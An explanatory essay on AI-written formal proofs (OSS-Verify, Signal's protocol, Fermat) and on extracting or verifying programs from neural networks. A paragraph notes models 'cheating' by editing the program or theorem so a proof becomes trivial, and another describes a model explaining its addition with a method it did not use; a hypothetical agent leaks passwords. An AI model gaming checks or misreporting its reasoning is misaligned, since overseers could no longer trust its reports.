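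Other projects report saving time. In June 2026, Lean's developers described how AI helped verify the borrow checker of the programming language Move, the component that rejects programs that misuse references to data. The work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel ported CompCert, a verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks. An early version of CompCert took about three person-years, but its developers had no finished proof to follow, as the agents did. People still do much of the work of connecting the tools. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* lists incompatible versions of Lean, Rust features that the translators could not handle, and basic lemmas that nobody had yet proven.

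In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that falling costs would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argued that proofs suit language models unusually well because the checker rejects any invalid proof a model hallucinates, and the model then tries again. This is right about mistakes within a proof, but the work on cryptographic code found that models still try to "cheat". An AI with permission to edit the program or the theorem can make its task easier without writing an invalid step. For example, it could make the program do nothing, and then it is trivial to prove that the program never crashes.

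### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic carried out its October project, OSS-Verify, with Theorem, a company that specialises in program verification. They needed specifications for many libraries, and writing these by hand would have taken far too long, so they used fuzz tests instead.

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and records any that make it crash. Since a library is not a complete program, its developers write a fuzz harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions. For a compression library, the harness might compress the bytes, decompress the result, and deliberately crash if the output differs from the original. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such harnesses continuously for many open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, because the number of inputs of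 up to 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

OSS-Verify, described in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), replaces this sampling with a proof. It first compiles the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. The compiler adds checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash, so a proof that the program never crashes also rules out invalid accesses. Software then generates a theorem from the compiled program and mathematical models of the processor and Linux. The theorem states that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB, however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places the program in memory. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

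If Claude finds a real bug, the theorem is false and can't be proved. Claude then patches the library, and the software generates a new theorem for the patched version, which Claude tries to prove. To discourage patches that simply remove much of the program's functionality, the scoring system penalises every patch and rewards Claude for proving which inputs the patch affects. It also logs all patches for an audit. The resulting theorems therefore apply to the libraries with Claude's repairs and don't guarantee anything about copies without them.

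The project found hundreds of bugs. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, lists several, including one in libexpat, a widely used program for reading XML files. Another bug let a counter fall below zero during decompression, which could cause the program to write outside its permitted memory. A third, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers rarely reach such cases because they mostly use small inputs, which are quicker to test.

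Accounts of the proofs' total length vary. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives a figure that fits what is known about the individual proofs. Lim and colleagues put a typical proof at about 600,000 lines, which would make about 143 million lines for 239 entry points. A total of 180 million implies an average of about 753,000, which is plausible if a few proofs are much longer than the rest. A total of a billion lines is much less credible, because it would require an average of 4.2 million, seven times the typical length.

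The proofs were expensive to generate, and Lim and colleagues say this cost is one of the things that must come down before verification can become routine. Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of proofs to help lower it. Many libraries depend on the same smaller libraries, so one proof about a shared component could save work in several places.

People don't need to read the 180 million lines, but they do need to trust the harness, the theorem, the models of RISC-V and Linux, the Rocq checker and the computer it runs on. The Linux model covers only programs that run a single thread and contain all the library code they use, whereas many real applications run several threads and load shared libraries. Most laptops and phones use x86 or Arm processors, so their compiled code differs from the code Claude verified. The theorems do not cover those machines, although the bugs that Claude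 fixed in the source code may well affect them too.

### What a harness leaves out

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, think harnesses make poor specifications. Developers write a harness to feed data into a library quickly, and it usually calls a few functions in a fixed order. A proof about the harness covers only that way of using the library.

They illustrate this with a small invented library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. Suppose the stream contains 64 bytes, and a program reads 40 and then asks for another 40. Only 24 are left, so the second read should stop after those 24. But the library compares the request with the stream's total size instead of the number of bytes left. Because 40 is less than 64, it copies all 40 and reads 16 bytes beyond the end. The harness opens the stream, reads only once and closes it, so a proof that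 the harness never crashes is correct, even though an ordinary program that reads twice triggers the bug.

To find out how much real harnesses omit, the team studied 29 of the libraries Claude had worked on. On average, the harness called 22.1% of the functions a library offers to other programs. The share was 58.0% for the compression library zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format. The team then used AI to build broader harnesses that call functions in any order the library's documentation allows. These called 89.3% of the functions on average, and testing with them uncovered more bugs.

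Nobody has yet proven the broader harnesses free of crashes, and Lim and colleagues have published them as a challenge. A conventional harness starts from a clean state and makes a few calls. A broader one can make any number of calls, and each may change what the next one does, so a proof needs an invariant that holds after every legal sequence. In the invented library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the stream. Real libraries have intricate data structures in memory, and a proof requires finding invariants for all of them.

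The results so far only partly answer the question that Necula and Lee's work left open. Claude could not have covered 64 MB of input by following every possible run, so its proofs must have contained many loop invariants. Lim and colleagues expect the next step to need much more help in working out what each function requires and guarantees. They think it may also require working from the source program instead of machine code, because the programmer's abstractions are still visible there.

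### Signal, down to the machine code

DeepMind chose a narrower target and a much richer specification. Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, and WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol. A public project called Signal Shot was already trying to verify the protocol and its Rust code in Lean. Its partners are Signal, Lean's developers and the Beneficial AI Foundation, where Tegmark represents the project. On 10 November 2026, DeepMind announced its own result, which it produced with AlphaProof Code, a system of cooperating AI agents.

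The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH lets two people establish a shared secret even if one is offline. The Triple Ratchet keeps changing the encryption keys during the conversation, so that someone who steals one key cannot read everything sent before or after. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that researchers and AI models together translated these goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents based on Google's Gemini wrote the proofs and then audited them, marking 1% of the code for people to examine again.

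The whole process took four weeks of calendar time, which is not directly comparable with the 20.5 person-years of the seL4 proof. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, DeepMind has not disclosed the cost, and its researchers said the Signal Foundation's earlier work verifying parts of the code had helped them go faster.

The agents verified libsignal, the library that Signal uses, after it had been compiled for 64-bit Arm processors. They therefore did not have to trust the compiler, because any error it introduced would be in the code they checked. But they first had to define in Lean what each instruction does and how memory, system calls and Linux processes behave. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that reasoning about the protocol took just over 1.2 million lines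 of Lean, while connecting that reasoning to the machine instructions took 5.3 million, more than 80% of the combined length of these two main parts.

About 26,000 further lines contain the specifications and the description of the machine, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. Lean cannot check whether these lines are right, because it checks the proofs against them. There is one such line for every 250 lines of proof, so reviewers have far less to read than the full proof. But these lines are still three times as long as the C code of the seL4 kernel, and one wrong line could make a theorem weaker than it looks.

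The researchers tested for this by putting two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of Signal's code. In both cases the system proved that the altered code was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove it secure, since an AI can fail to find a proof of something true. It also shows that the specifications were strict enough to exclude at least these two mistakes. But two known bugs are a small sample, and they cannot show how well the specifications would guard against a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the code they verified.

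According to Libnanews, the proofs also use contracts and assumptions in place of the low-level cryptography. A contract describes what a component should do, for example that decrypting an encrypted message with the right key returns the original. If the real component doesn't meet its contract, the theorem doesn't apply to the real program. AI-written proofs about algorithms such as ML-KEM could remove some of these assumptions if they cover the code that Signal runs. Others will remain, because modern encryption depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in any practical time, and nobody has proven that they are.

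DeepMind researchers Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri said that nobody had previously verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol by any method. That is a substantial achievement, but a proof about one compiled library does not carry over to another. WhatsApp uses the same protocol in a different app, so ETV Bharat's headline went too far in saying the system had proven that WhatsApp's encryption works. The proof also does not cover the rest of the Signal app, or protect someone whose phone an attacker still controls.

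### Thirteen million lines for Fermat

AI has produced even longer proofs in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected it to take years to translate the proof into a form a computer could check. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had done it in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The result is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics that people have built in Lean. People gave only occasional high-level guidance, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, although about 7% of the substantive lines came from earlier attempts.

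The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November is longer still, at 17 million lines, and Claude had no finished human proof to translate. Mathematicians still have to understand the argument. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, says the way to real understanding "will be long and difficult". Bridson's institute offers $1 million for a solution, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the institute waits at least two years after publication before considering a prize. A safety proof needs no such wait, because a chip that checks proofs only has to confirm that the proof is valid.

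| Proof | Length | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | About 200,000 lines of Isabelle | The kernel's specification and the assumptions about hardware |
| 239 harnesses for 123 libraries | About 180 million lines of Rocq | The harnesses, the theorem, and the models of RISC-V and Linux |
| Signal's protocol library | About 6.5 million lines of Lean | About 26,000 lines of specification and machine model |
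| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines of Lean | The theorem's statement and the permitted axioms |
| Riemann Hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | The theorem's statement and the permitted axioms |

Software is difficult even for systems that can do this, although most proofs about programs involve much simpler mathematics. In the work on cryptographic code, more than half of the proof text belonged to theorems with proofs of under 100 lines. Part of the difficulty is that the statements are much longer. A mathematician can check a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in minutes, whereas Signal's experts had to describe what an attacker can do, what should stay secret and when, and how an Arm processor works. The company Succinct met the same problem when it used Claude to verify cryptographic protocols. Its *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing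 and auditing the definitions and theorem statements was harder than proving the theorems, and took up most of the human effort.

Another difference is that Wiles had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas the first theorem someone writes about a program is often false because the program has a bug. For each library, Claude therefore had to decide whether a failed proof meant it should find a better argument or fix the code. A mathematical theorem also stays proven, while each new version of a library needs more proof work.

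Finally, nobody may have written down what a program is supposed to do. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that the rules of mathematics have been settled for centuries, whereas an application's designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. Anthropic measured how much this matters in a study of 21 known bugs, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reported in December. Each bug broke a rule that the software should have obeyed. The researchers asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to look for the bugs by trying to prove the code correct in ordinary prose, with no proof checker. It found all 21 when they told it the rule, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code.

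Some newer models could recall most of the older bugs from their training data, so the scores may overstate their skill. But memory cannot easily explain the gap between eight and 21, because the same model faced the same bugs both times. The study suggests that AI is already very good at finding violations of a stated requirement but considerably worse at working out the requirement for itself. AI is improving at the related task of reviewing code without attempting a proof. Given only the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

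Anthropic's researchers also found a previously unknown flaw in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks whether a small program is safe to run inside the kernel. Necula and Lee's proof checker did the same job for packet filters, but eBPF programs come without proofs, so the verifier has to analyse each program itself.

### The author of the proof

In these projects, Claude and Gemini wrote proofs about C libraries, a messaging protocol and whole numbers, not about the behaviour of an AI system. Claude can prove that an image decoder never crashes, but nobody has proven anything comparable about what Claude will do when a user gives it access to a computer. The checkers would have accepted the same proofs from any author, so a valid proof is no evidence that its author is safe.

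Verified software can still limit the damage an AI does. If a decompression library has no memory errors, neither a human attacker nor an AI can use one to take over the machine. But an AI agent with legitimate access doesn't need to break in. Suppose a user allows an agent to send messages through Signal, and it sends the user's passwords to a stranger. DeepMind's theorem would still hold, and Signal would deliver the passwords with its encryption intact.

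## Can what a neural network has learned be turned into verifiable code?

Researchers can now turn some small neural networks into short programs, and have proven at least one of these programs correct. In large language models, they have replaced only some parts with readable code. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan requires much more, because it would use neural networks only for learning and then deploy verified software that does the same work.

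### Why train a network first?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The loss changes smoothly with each weight, so calculus can show how much it would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates for all the weights is the gradient. Each training step moves the weights a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

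new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

A single gradient gives the direction in which to adjust every weight in a network, even one with a billion weights. Ordinary programs have no such gradient, because a change such as replacing ">" with "<" alters what a program does abruptly, and there is no halfway version to try. A program of only 50 symbols, each of 30 possible kinds, could take 30^50 forms, or about 7 × 10^73.

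Because this advantage, called differentiability, matters only during training, Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance when verified software replaces a trained network.

This argument combines two claims. The first, that ordinary code can do a trained network's calculations just as fast, is true only because the network is already a long list of multiplications and additions that anyone could write out as a program. The second, that some program does the same job and is simple enough to verify, is much less certain. Extraction helps only if it finds a simpler program, because a program that copied a network with 3 billion weights would contain 3 billion unexplained numbers and be no easier to verify than the original.

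### From a trained network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested whether a fully automatic method could do this for simple tasks. Tegmark was one of the team. Their method, MIPS, starts with a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one item at a time and keeps a memory called the hidden state. At step i, a small network f computes the new hidden state h from the previous one and the current input x, and another small network g computes the output y:

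h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i) and y_i = g(h_i)

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that gets all 65,536 examples in a test batch right. Even a tiny network's weights look random, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. For example, one can rotate or stretch the space of hidden states and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. MIPS uses this freedom to put the weights into a simpler standard form, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. After this clean-up, MIPS turned a network that adds the last five numbers it has read into a program that stores those numbers and adds them. Without the clean-up, the extracted program was full of constants such as 198 and 483.

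The next step is to make the hidden states discrete. A hidden state can be any point in a continuous space, but on many of these tasks the points form tight clusters or a regular grid, so MIPS treats them as bits or whole numbers. Suppose the hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the values can be written as 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. MIPS keeps only k.

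Once the states are discrete, a lookup table can describe the whole network by listing the next state and output for each state and input. MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python template.

### Binary addition, from network to proof

For binary addition, the network reads two strings of ten bits, starting with the lowest digits. About 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four clusters, which is the number needed to store two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11, and kept the labelling that gave the shortest program. One bit turned out to be the output digit and the other the carry. The network had learned this table:

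| Carry in | First bit | Second bit | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS reduced it to two rules. The output is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and the carry is 1 if at least two of them are. Children learn the same method for decimal numbers. To add 3 (11 in binary) and 1 (01), the program adds 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. It then adds 1, 0 and the carry, and again writes 0 and carries 1. It then writes the carry, which gives 100, or 4.

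The researchers translated the Python program into Dafny by hand and wrote the specification and loop invariants themselves. The most important invariant states what the carry must be at each position, given the digits before it. Dafny then confirmed that the program always gives the same result as Dafny's own addition of 10-bit numbers.

The proof in the published Dafny code covers only strings of ten bits, which represent the numbers 0 to 1,023, although Tegmark said in a talk that it covers "any numbers whatsoever". A laptop could test all 2^20 pairs of such strings, about a million, in seconds. The same invariant should work for longer strings, but the specification would have to define addition without fixing the length.

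Nobody proved that the network and the program always agree. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would not require that proof, because developers would discard the network and prove that the program meets its specification. The proof would fail if extraction had introduced a mistake that violated the specification, but a mistake that the specification did not cover would go undetected and might make the program perform worse than the network.

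### Where MIPS failed

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, each with a program that got every test answer right. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo example inputs and outputs and three attempts to write a program for each task. It solved 30, including 11 that MIPS did not, while MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Today's language models are far more capable, so this comparison is out of date.

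MIPS failed on 30 of the 62 tasks, even though all of them had short algorithms and the researchers had already dropped every task that the network could not learn perfectly. It solved addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7, although the network for base 3 was almost as small as the one for base 2.

Sometimes noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it. In other cases, such as finding which number occurs most often in a list, the network used continuous quantities that MIPS could not represent. Michaud and colleagues say many of the failures were near misses, which better training might fix.

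Larger hidden states are a harder problem. A state of b bits has 2^b clusters, which can be labeled in (2^b)! ways: 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. A better search would not need to try them all, but a language model's internal state contains thousands of numbers for each word.

### Extracting programs from transformers

Modern language models are transformers, not recurrent networks. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words). Its attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other layers then process each position separately. Transformers are hard to interpret partly because they often store many features in overlapping combinations of the same numbers, which researchers call superposition.

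One solution is to design a transformer that can be converted into code after training. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which each attention head copies a single earlier value and each small arithmetic unit usually combines only two values. Each choice of what to copy or combine starts as a smooth blend of the options, so gradients work as usual. Training gradually forces every blend towards a single option, and software then converts the result into Python.

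The extracted programs reached a reported accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot represent. However, their average accuracy on binary addition over three training runs was 0.99, so at least one run produced a faulty adder, which no one could prove correct.

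Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated small, ordinary transformers into RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Under one simplifying assumption, they can translate a whole transformer exactly, but the resulting program may be enormous. A four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines. After the researchers removed everything that had little effect on the answers, three lines remained, which in effect count the characters and output the most common one.

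The researchers counted an extraction as successful if the program agreed with the model on at least 90% of inputs, and they succeeded on 17 of 28 tasks. This level of agreement is good evidence about how a model works, but a program that replaced the model could behave differently on up to one input in ten.

All 17 successes involved models that could handle much longer inputs than they had trained on, and the method did not work on models that could not. Huang and colleagues suggest that the latter rely on rules of thumb that work only at familiar lengths, in which case there is no short algorithm to extract. If so, better tools alone will not make every capable network readable. Developers would also have to train networks in ways that favour simple algorithms, as Zhang and colleagues did.

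### Writing the program directly

A language model can also write an algorithm as code from the start, so nobody has to interpret the model's weights. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 requires 49. Anyone can confirm that the new method is correct by expanding the algebra.

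Such systems make the search through possible programs manageable because a language model mostly proposes changes that make sense. But they need an evaluator that can score programs automatically, which is easy to build for matrix multiplication and much harder for a conversation with a patient. A high score also doesn't prove that a program is correct, so a safety-critical program would still need the kind of verification that vericoding provides.

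The code a model writes may not describe what the model itself does. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. This mismatch is harmless for addition, because the school method is correct and easy to verify, but a model has no textbook method to give for a skill that nobody has written down.

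### Does every skill have a short program?

Addition is an unusually favourable case because people knew a short algorithm for it long before neural networks existed. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves point out that learned systems for translation, image generation and conversation outperform anything people know how to program. Short programs for these skills may exist, but decades of programming have not produced any.

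Some networks may have no simple equivalent program. A program that recognises cats in photographs must cope with different breeds, poses, angles and lighting, and with cats half hidden behind a chair, so it might have to contain a great deal of detail about what cats look like. For language, Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could express a whole model, because the training data is so varied. But they think a language model might contain simple programs for particular tasks. One known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Their method extracted this mechanism from a small model that had learned to copy strings.

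Tegmark has a partial answer to this objection. In the talk about binary addition, he predicted that the vast majority of a large language model's parameters will turn out to store facts, not algorithms. For instance, his group had found a map of the world inside the model Llama 2. If developers could move the facts into a database, they would need to verify only the much smaller program that uses it.

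Keeping facts in a database, separate from the algorithms, would work well for some requirements. A proof that a program never sends data over the internet could hold whatever the database contained, but a proof that a medical program never recommends a fatal dose would depend on the entries for each drug. Facts and algorithms are also hard to separate in a skill like vision. Knowledge of how a cat's ear looks from every angle could count as a huge table of facts or as part of the procedure for recognising cats.

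### How much of a language model can code replace?

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried replacing parts of four real language models with code. The largest, Llama-3B, has about 3 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 samples showing which earlier tokens each attention head drew on, and asked it to write a Python program that predicts this pattern from the text alone. The resulting 1,664 programs, one for each head, cost about $150 in total.

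They then inserted the best-fitting programs into three of the models. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by an average of 16% in the best case. They measured this on the same simple stories they had used to write the programs. On multiple-choice tests of science and everyday reasoning, they could replace 30–40% of the heads without a significant drop in scores.

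Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method almost completely captures the function of up to 30–40% of the heads. Their own comparison suggests this is too generous. On the multiple-choice tests, deleting the same heads from GPT-2 did about as little damage as replacing them with programs until roughly half were gone, and in TinyLlama the same was true up to about a third. Many of these heads attend mainly to the first token and seem to contribute little. Once they replaced heads that contribute more, the programs clearly outperformed deletion, so the code does capture some of what those heads do.

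Each program also predicts only which tokens a head attends to. The model's weights still determine what information the head passes along, and the other layers remain neural, so nobody could use the hybrid to prove much about what the model will write.

Interpretability work on larger models has mostly aimed at explanation. Anthropic researchers studying addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku reported that their method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An explanation of how a model answered one prompt can reveal a surprising mechanism or a dangerous habit, but it does not supply a program that works on other prompts. *BlockCert* (2025), a proposal for certified extraction from transformers, also points out that researchers rarely present interpretability results in a form that outsiders can verify independently.

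### Does the extractable share grow with intelligence?

Tegmark illustrates his conjecture that they do grow together with the example of a scientist who invents a new algorithm for flying a rocket to a space station. People would ask her for the algorithm as code and verify it rather than put her on board to steer. The example suits his argument because rocket flight follows known equations and engineers can define a successful docking. The scientist could not, however, write down how she recognises a friend's face.

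Results from Hayes and colleagues offer some support for the related idea that larger models are easier for another AI to read. The average overlap between a head's real attention pattern and its best program was 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B. Hayes and colleagues suggest that heads in larger models have narrower, simpler functions. But their appendix gives lower averages for the two smaller models, 61% and 67%, and describes the matches in Llama-3B as generally moderate compared with those in GPT-2. Inconsistent figures from three small models can't establish a trend or show that it would extend to superintelligence.

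Even if the conjecture is true, a growing share might not be enough. Suppose one model has 100 skills and can export half of them, while its successor has 1,000 and can export 80%. The share has risen, but the number of skills that can't be exported has grown from 50 to 200. If those include the most valuable ones, companies will have a strong reason to keep deploying the network. A direct test would take models of increasing ability and compare each one's performance on a task with that of the best program it can write for the task.

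Tegmark and Omohundro also describe an option that does not require extraction, in which an inscrutable AI recommends actions and supplies a proof that each one is safe. The compiler CompCert already assigns variables to registers in a similar way. Its developers verified only the program that checks the assignment, not the one that finds it. This approach suits problems where a precise test can decide whether an answer is acceptable. But the hardware standard that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would still stop chips from running the network unless developers could prove something useful about the network itself.

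## What can be proven about a neural network itself?

Developers can also prove something about how a network behaves, rather than replace it with code. It helps that anyone who has a trained network's weights can write down exactly what it computes. Verification tools can already prove that a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions never gives certain kinds of wrong advice, or that no slight change to a particular photograph will alter an image classifier's answer. Nobody has yet proven anything comparable about a large language model.

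### A network with two units

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with two of these units and one input x between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose y sets the speed of a motor and must never exceed 0.6. Trying a few values of x suggests that y stays at or below 0.5, but a proof has to cover the infinitely many values in between.

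The simplest method computes a range for each part separately. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The method therefore gives y a minimum of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and a maximum of 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove the limit of 0.6. y could reach 1 only if x were 1 in the first unit and at most 0.5 in the second, which is impossible because both units receive the same x. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, calls errors of this kind "stupid mistakes" but adds that such methods work well in practice.

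A more careful method splits the problem at x = 0.5, where the second unit switches on:

- If x ≤ 0.5, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 0.5.
- If x ≥ 0.5, the second unit outputs x − 0.5, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Together the two cases give the exact range of y, 0 to 0.5, which proves the limit. The proof works because it keeps the expressions x and x − 0.5, so x cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Splitting into cases but tracking each unit's range separately would not have been enough. In the second case the first unit outputs 0.5 to 1 and the second 0 to 0.5, so those ranges alone would again allow y to reach 1.

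In this example, straight lines can replace the split into cases. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(z) is never less than z and never more than 0.5z + 0.25. With z = x − 0.5, these two lines become x − 0.5 and 0.5x. Therefore y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 and at least x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is never negative. The choice of line matters, because using 0 as the lower line would also be valid but would only show that y is at most 1. Leading verifiers adjust the slopes of the lines automatically to get the tightest result. In a larger network, the lines usually leave some slack at each unit, and the verifier splits into cases when the slack is too great to settle the question.

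### Up to 2^n cases

A ReLU is undecided if its input could be positive or negative for the network inputs under consideration. In the example, only the second unit is undecided, so there are two cases. With n undecided units there are up to 2^n cases, each an easy problem in linear arithmetic. Ten such units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90.

Many of these cases are impossible. If two units have inputs x − 0.3 and x − 0.7, the second can't be on while the first is off, which leaves three cases instead of four. A good verifier detects such contradictions early and discards every case that contains them.

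No such trick is likely to work quickly for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. They did this by translating a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. The problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate this condition:

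1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. A network can evaluate m conditions this way and add up the results, using a few extra units to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The total can reach m only if some choice of values satisfies every condition, so a verifier that was fast on every network could solve 3-SAT quickly. Nobody knows how to do that, and most experts think it is impossible.

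Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proofs being quick to check. Anyone can confirm that a network violates a requirement by running it on an input that causes the violation. Proving that no such input exists may require reasoning about a vast number of cases. Most experts expect that some true claims of this type have no short proof, so the proofs could be too long for even a fast checker to handle.

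Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were meant to replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes with less than 3 megabytes of weights. Each has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

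The researchers proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. For 41 networks, they also proved that the score for this advice stays within a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Those proofs took about four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million case splits, and the researchers ran out of time on the other four networks. They also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, and planned to retrain that network.

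They avoided most of the 2^300 cases by postponing splits. Their program looks for a violating input while temporarily allowing some ReLUs to have the wrong output, then corrects those outputs one at a time. It splits on a unit only after several attempts to correct that unit have failed. Once it had split on about a tenth of the units, the resulting limits often determined which case applied to each of the others.

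### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 aircraft problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved that the network met the requirement in 1,982 of them and violated it in the rest.

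| Benchmark | Parameters per network | What must hold | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | A controlled machine stays within its limits | 12 |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice is right throughout a stated region | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to one image do not alter its label | 200 |
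| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Slight changes to one image do not alter its label | 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to some or all pixels do not alter the label | 18 |

The 94% is a share of the competition's problems, not of the networks people use. Researchers propose the problems, often choosing ones that current tools have some chance of solving, and the entrants vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track. A deliberately basic tool solved 46% of the same problems. Entrants also tune their tools to the benchmarks. However, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rules for the previous year made entrants choose their settings before seeing the final test sets. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems in a harder set about image classifiers.

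Most of the image problems concern local robustness. The verifier starts with one image, lets every pixel become slightly lighter or darker, and tries to prove that the network's label stays the same for every resulting image. For the small vision transformers, the permitted change is 1/255 of the full brightness range, which a person would not notice. Each proof covers only one image and its slightly altered versions, so a new photograph needs a new proof.

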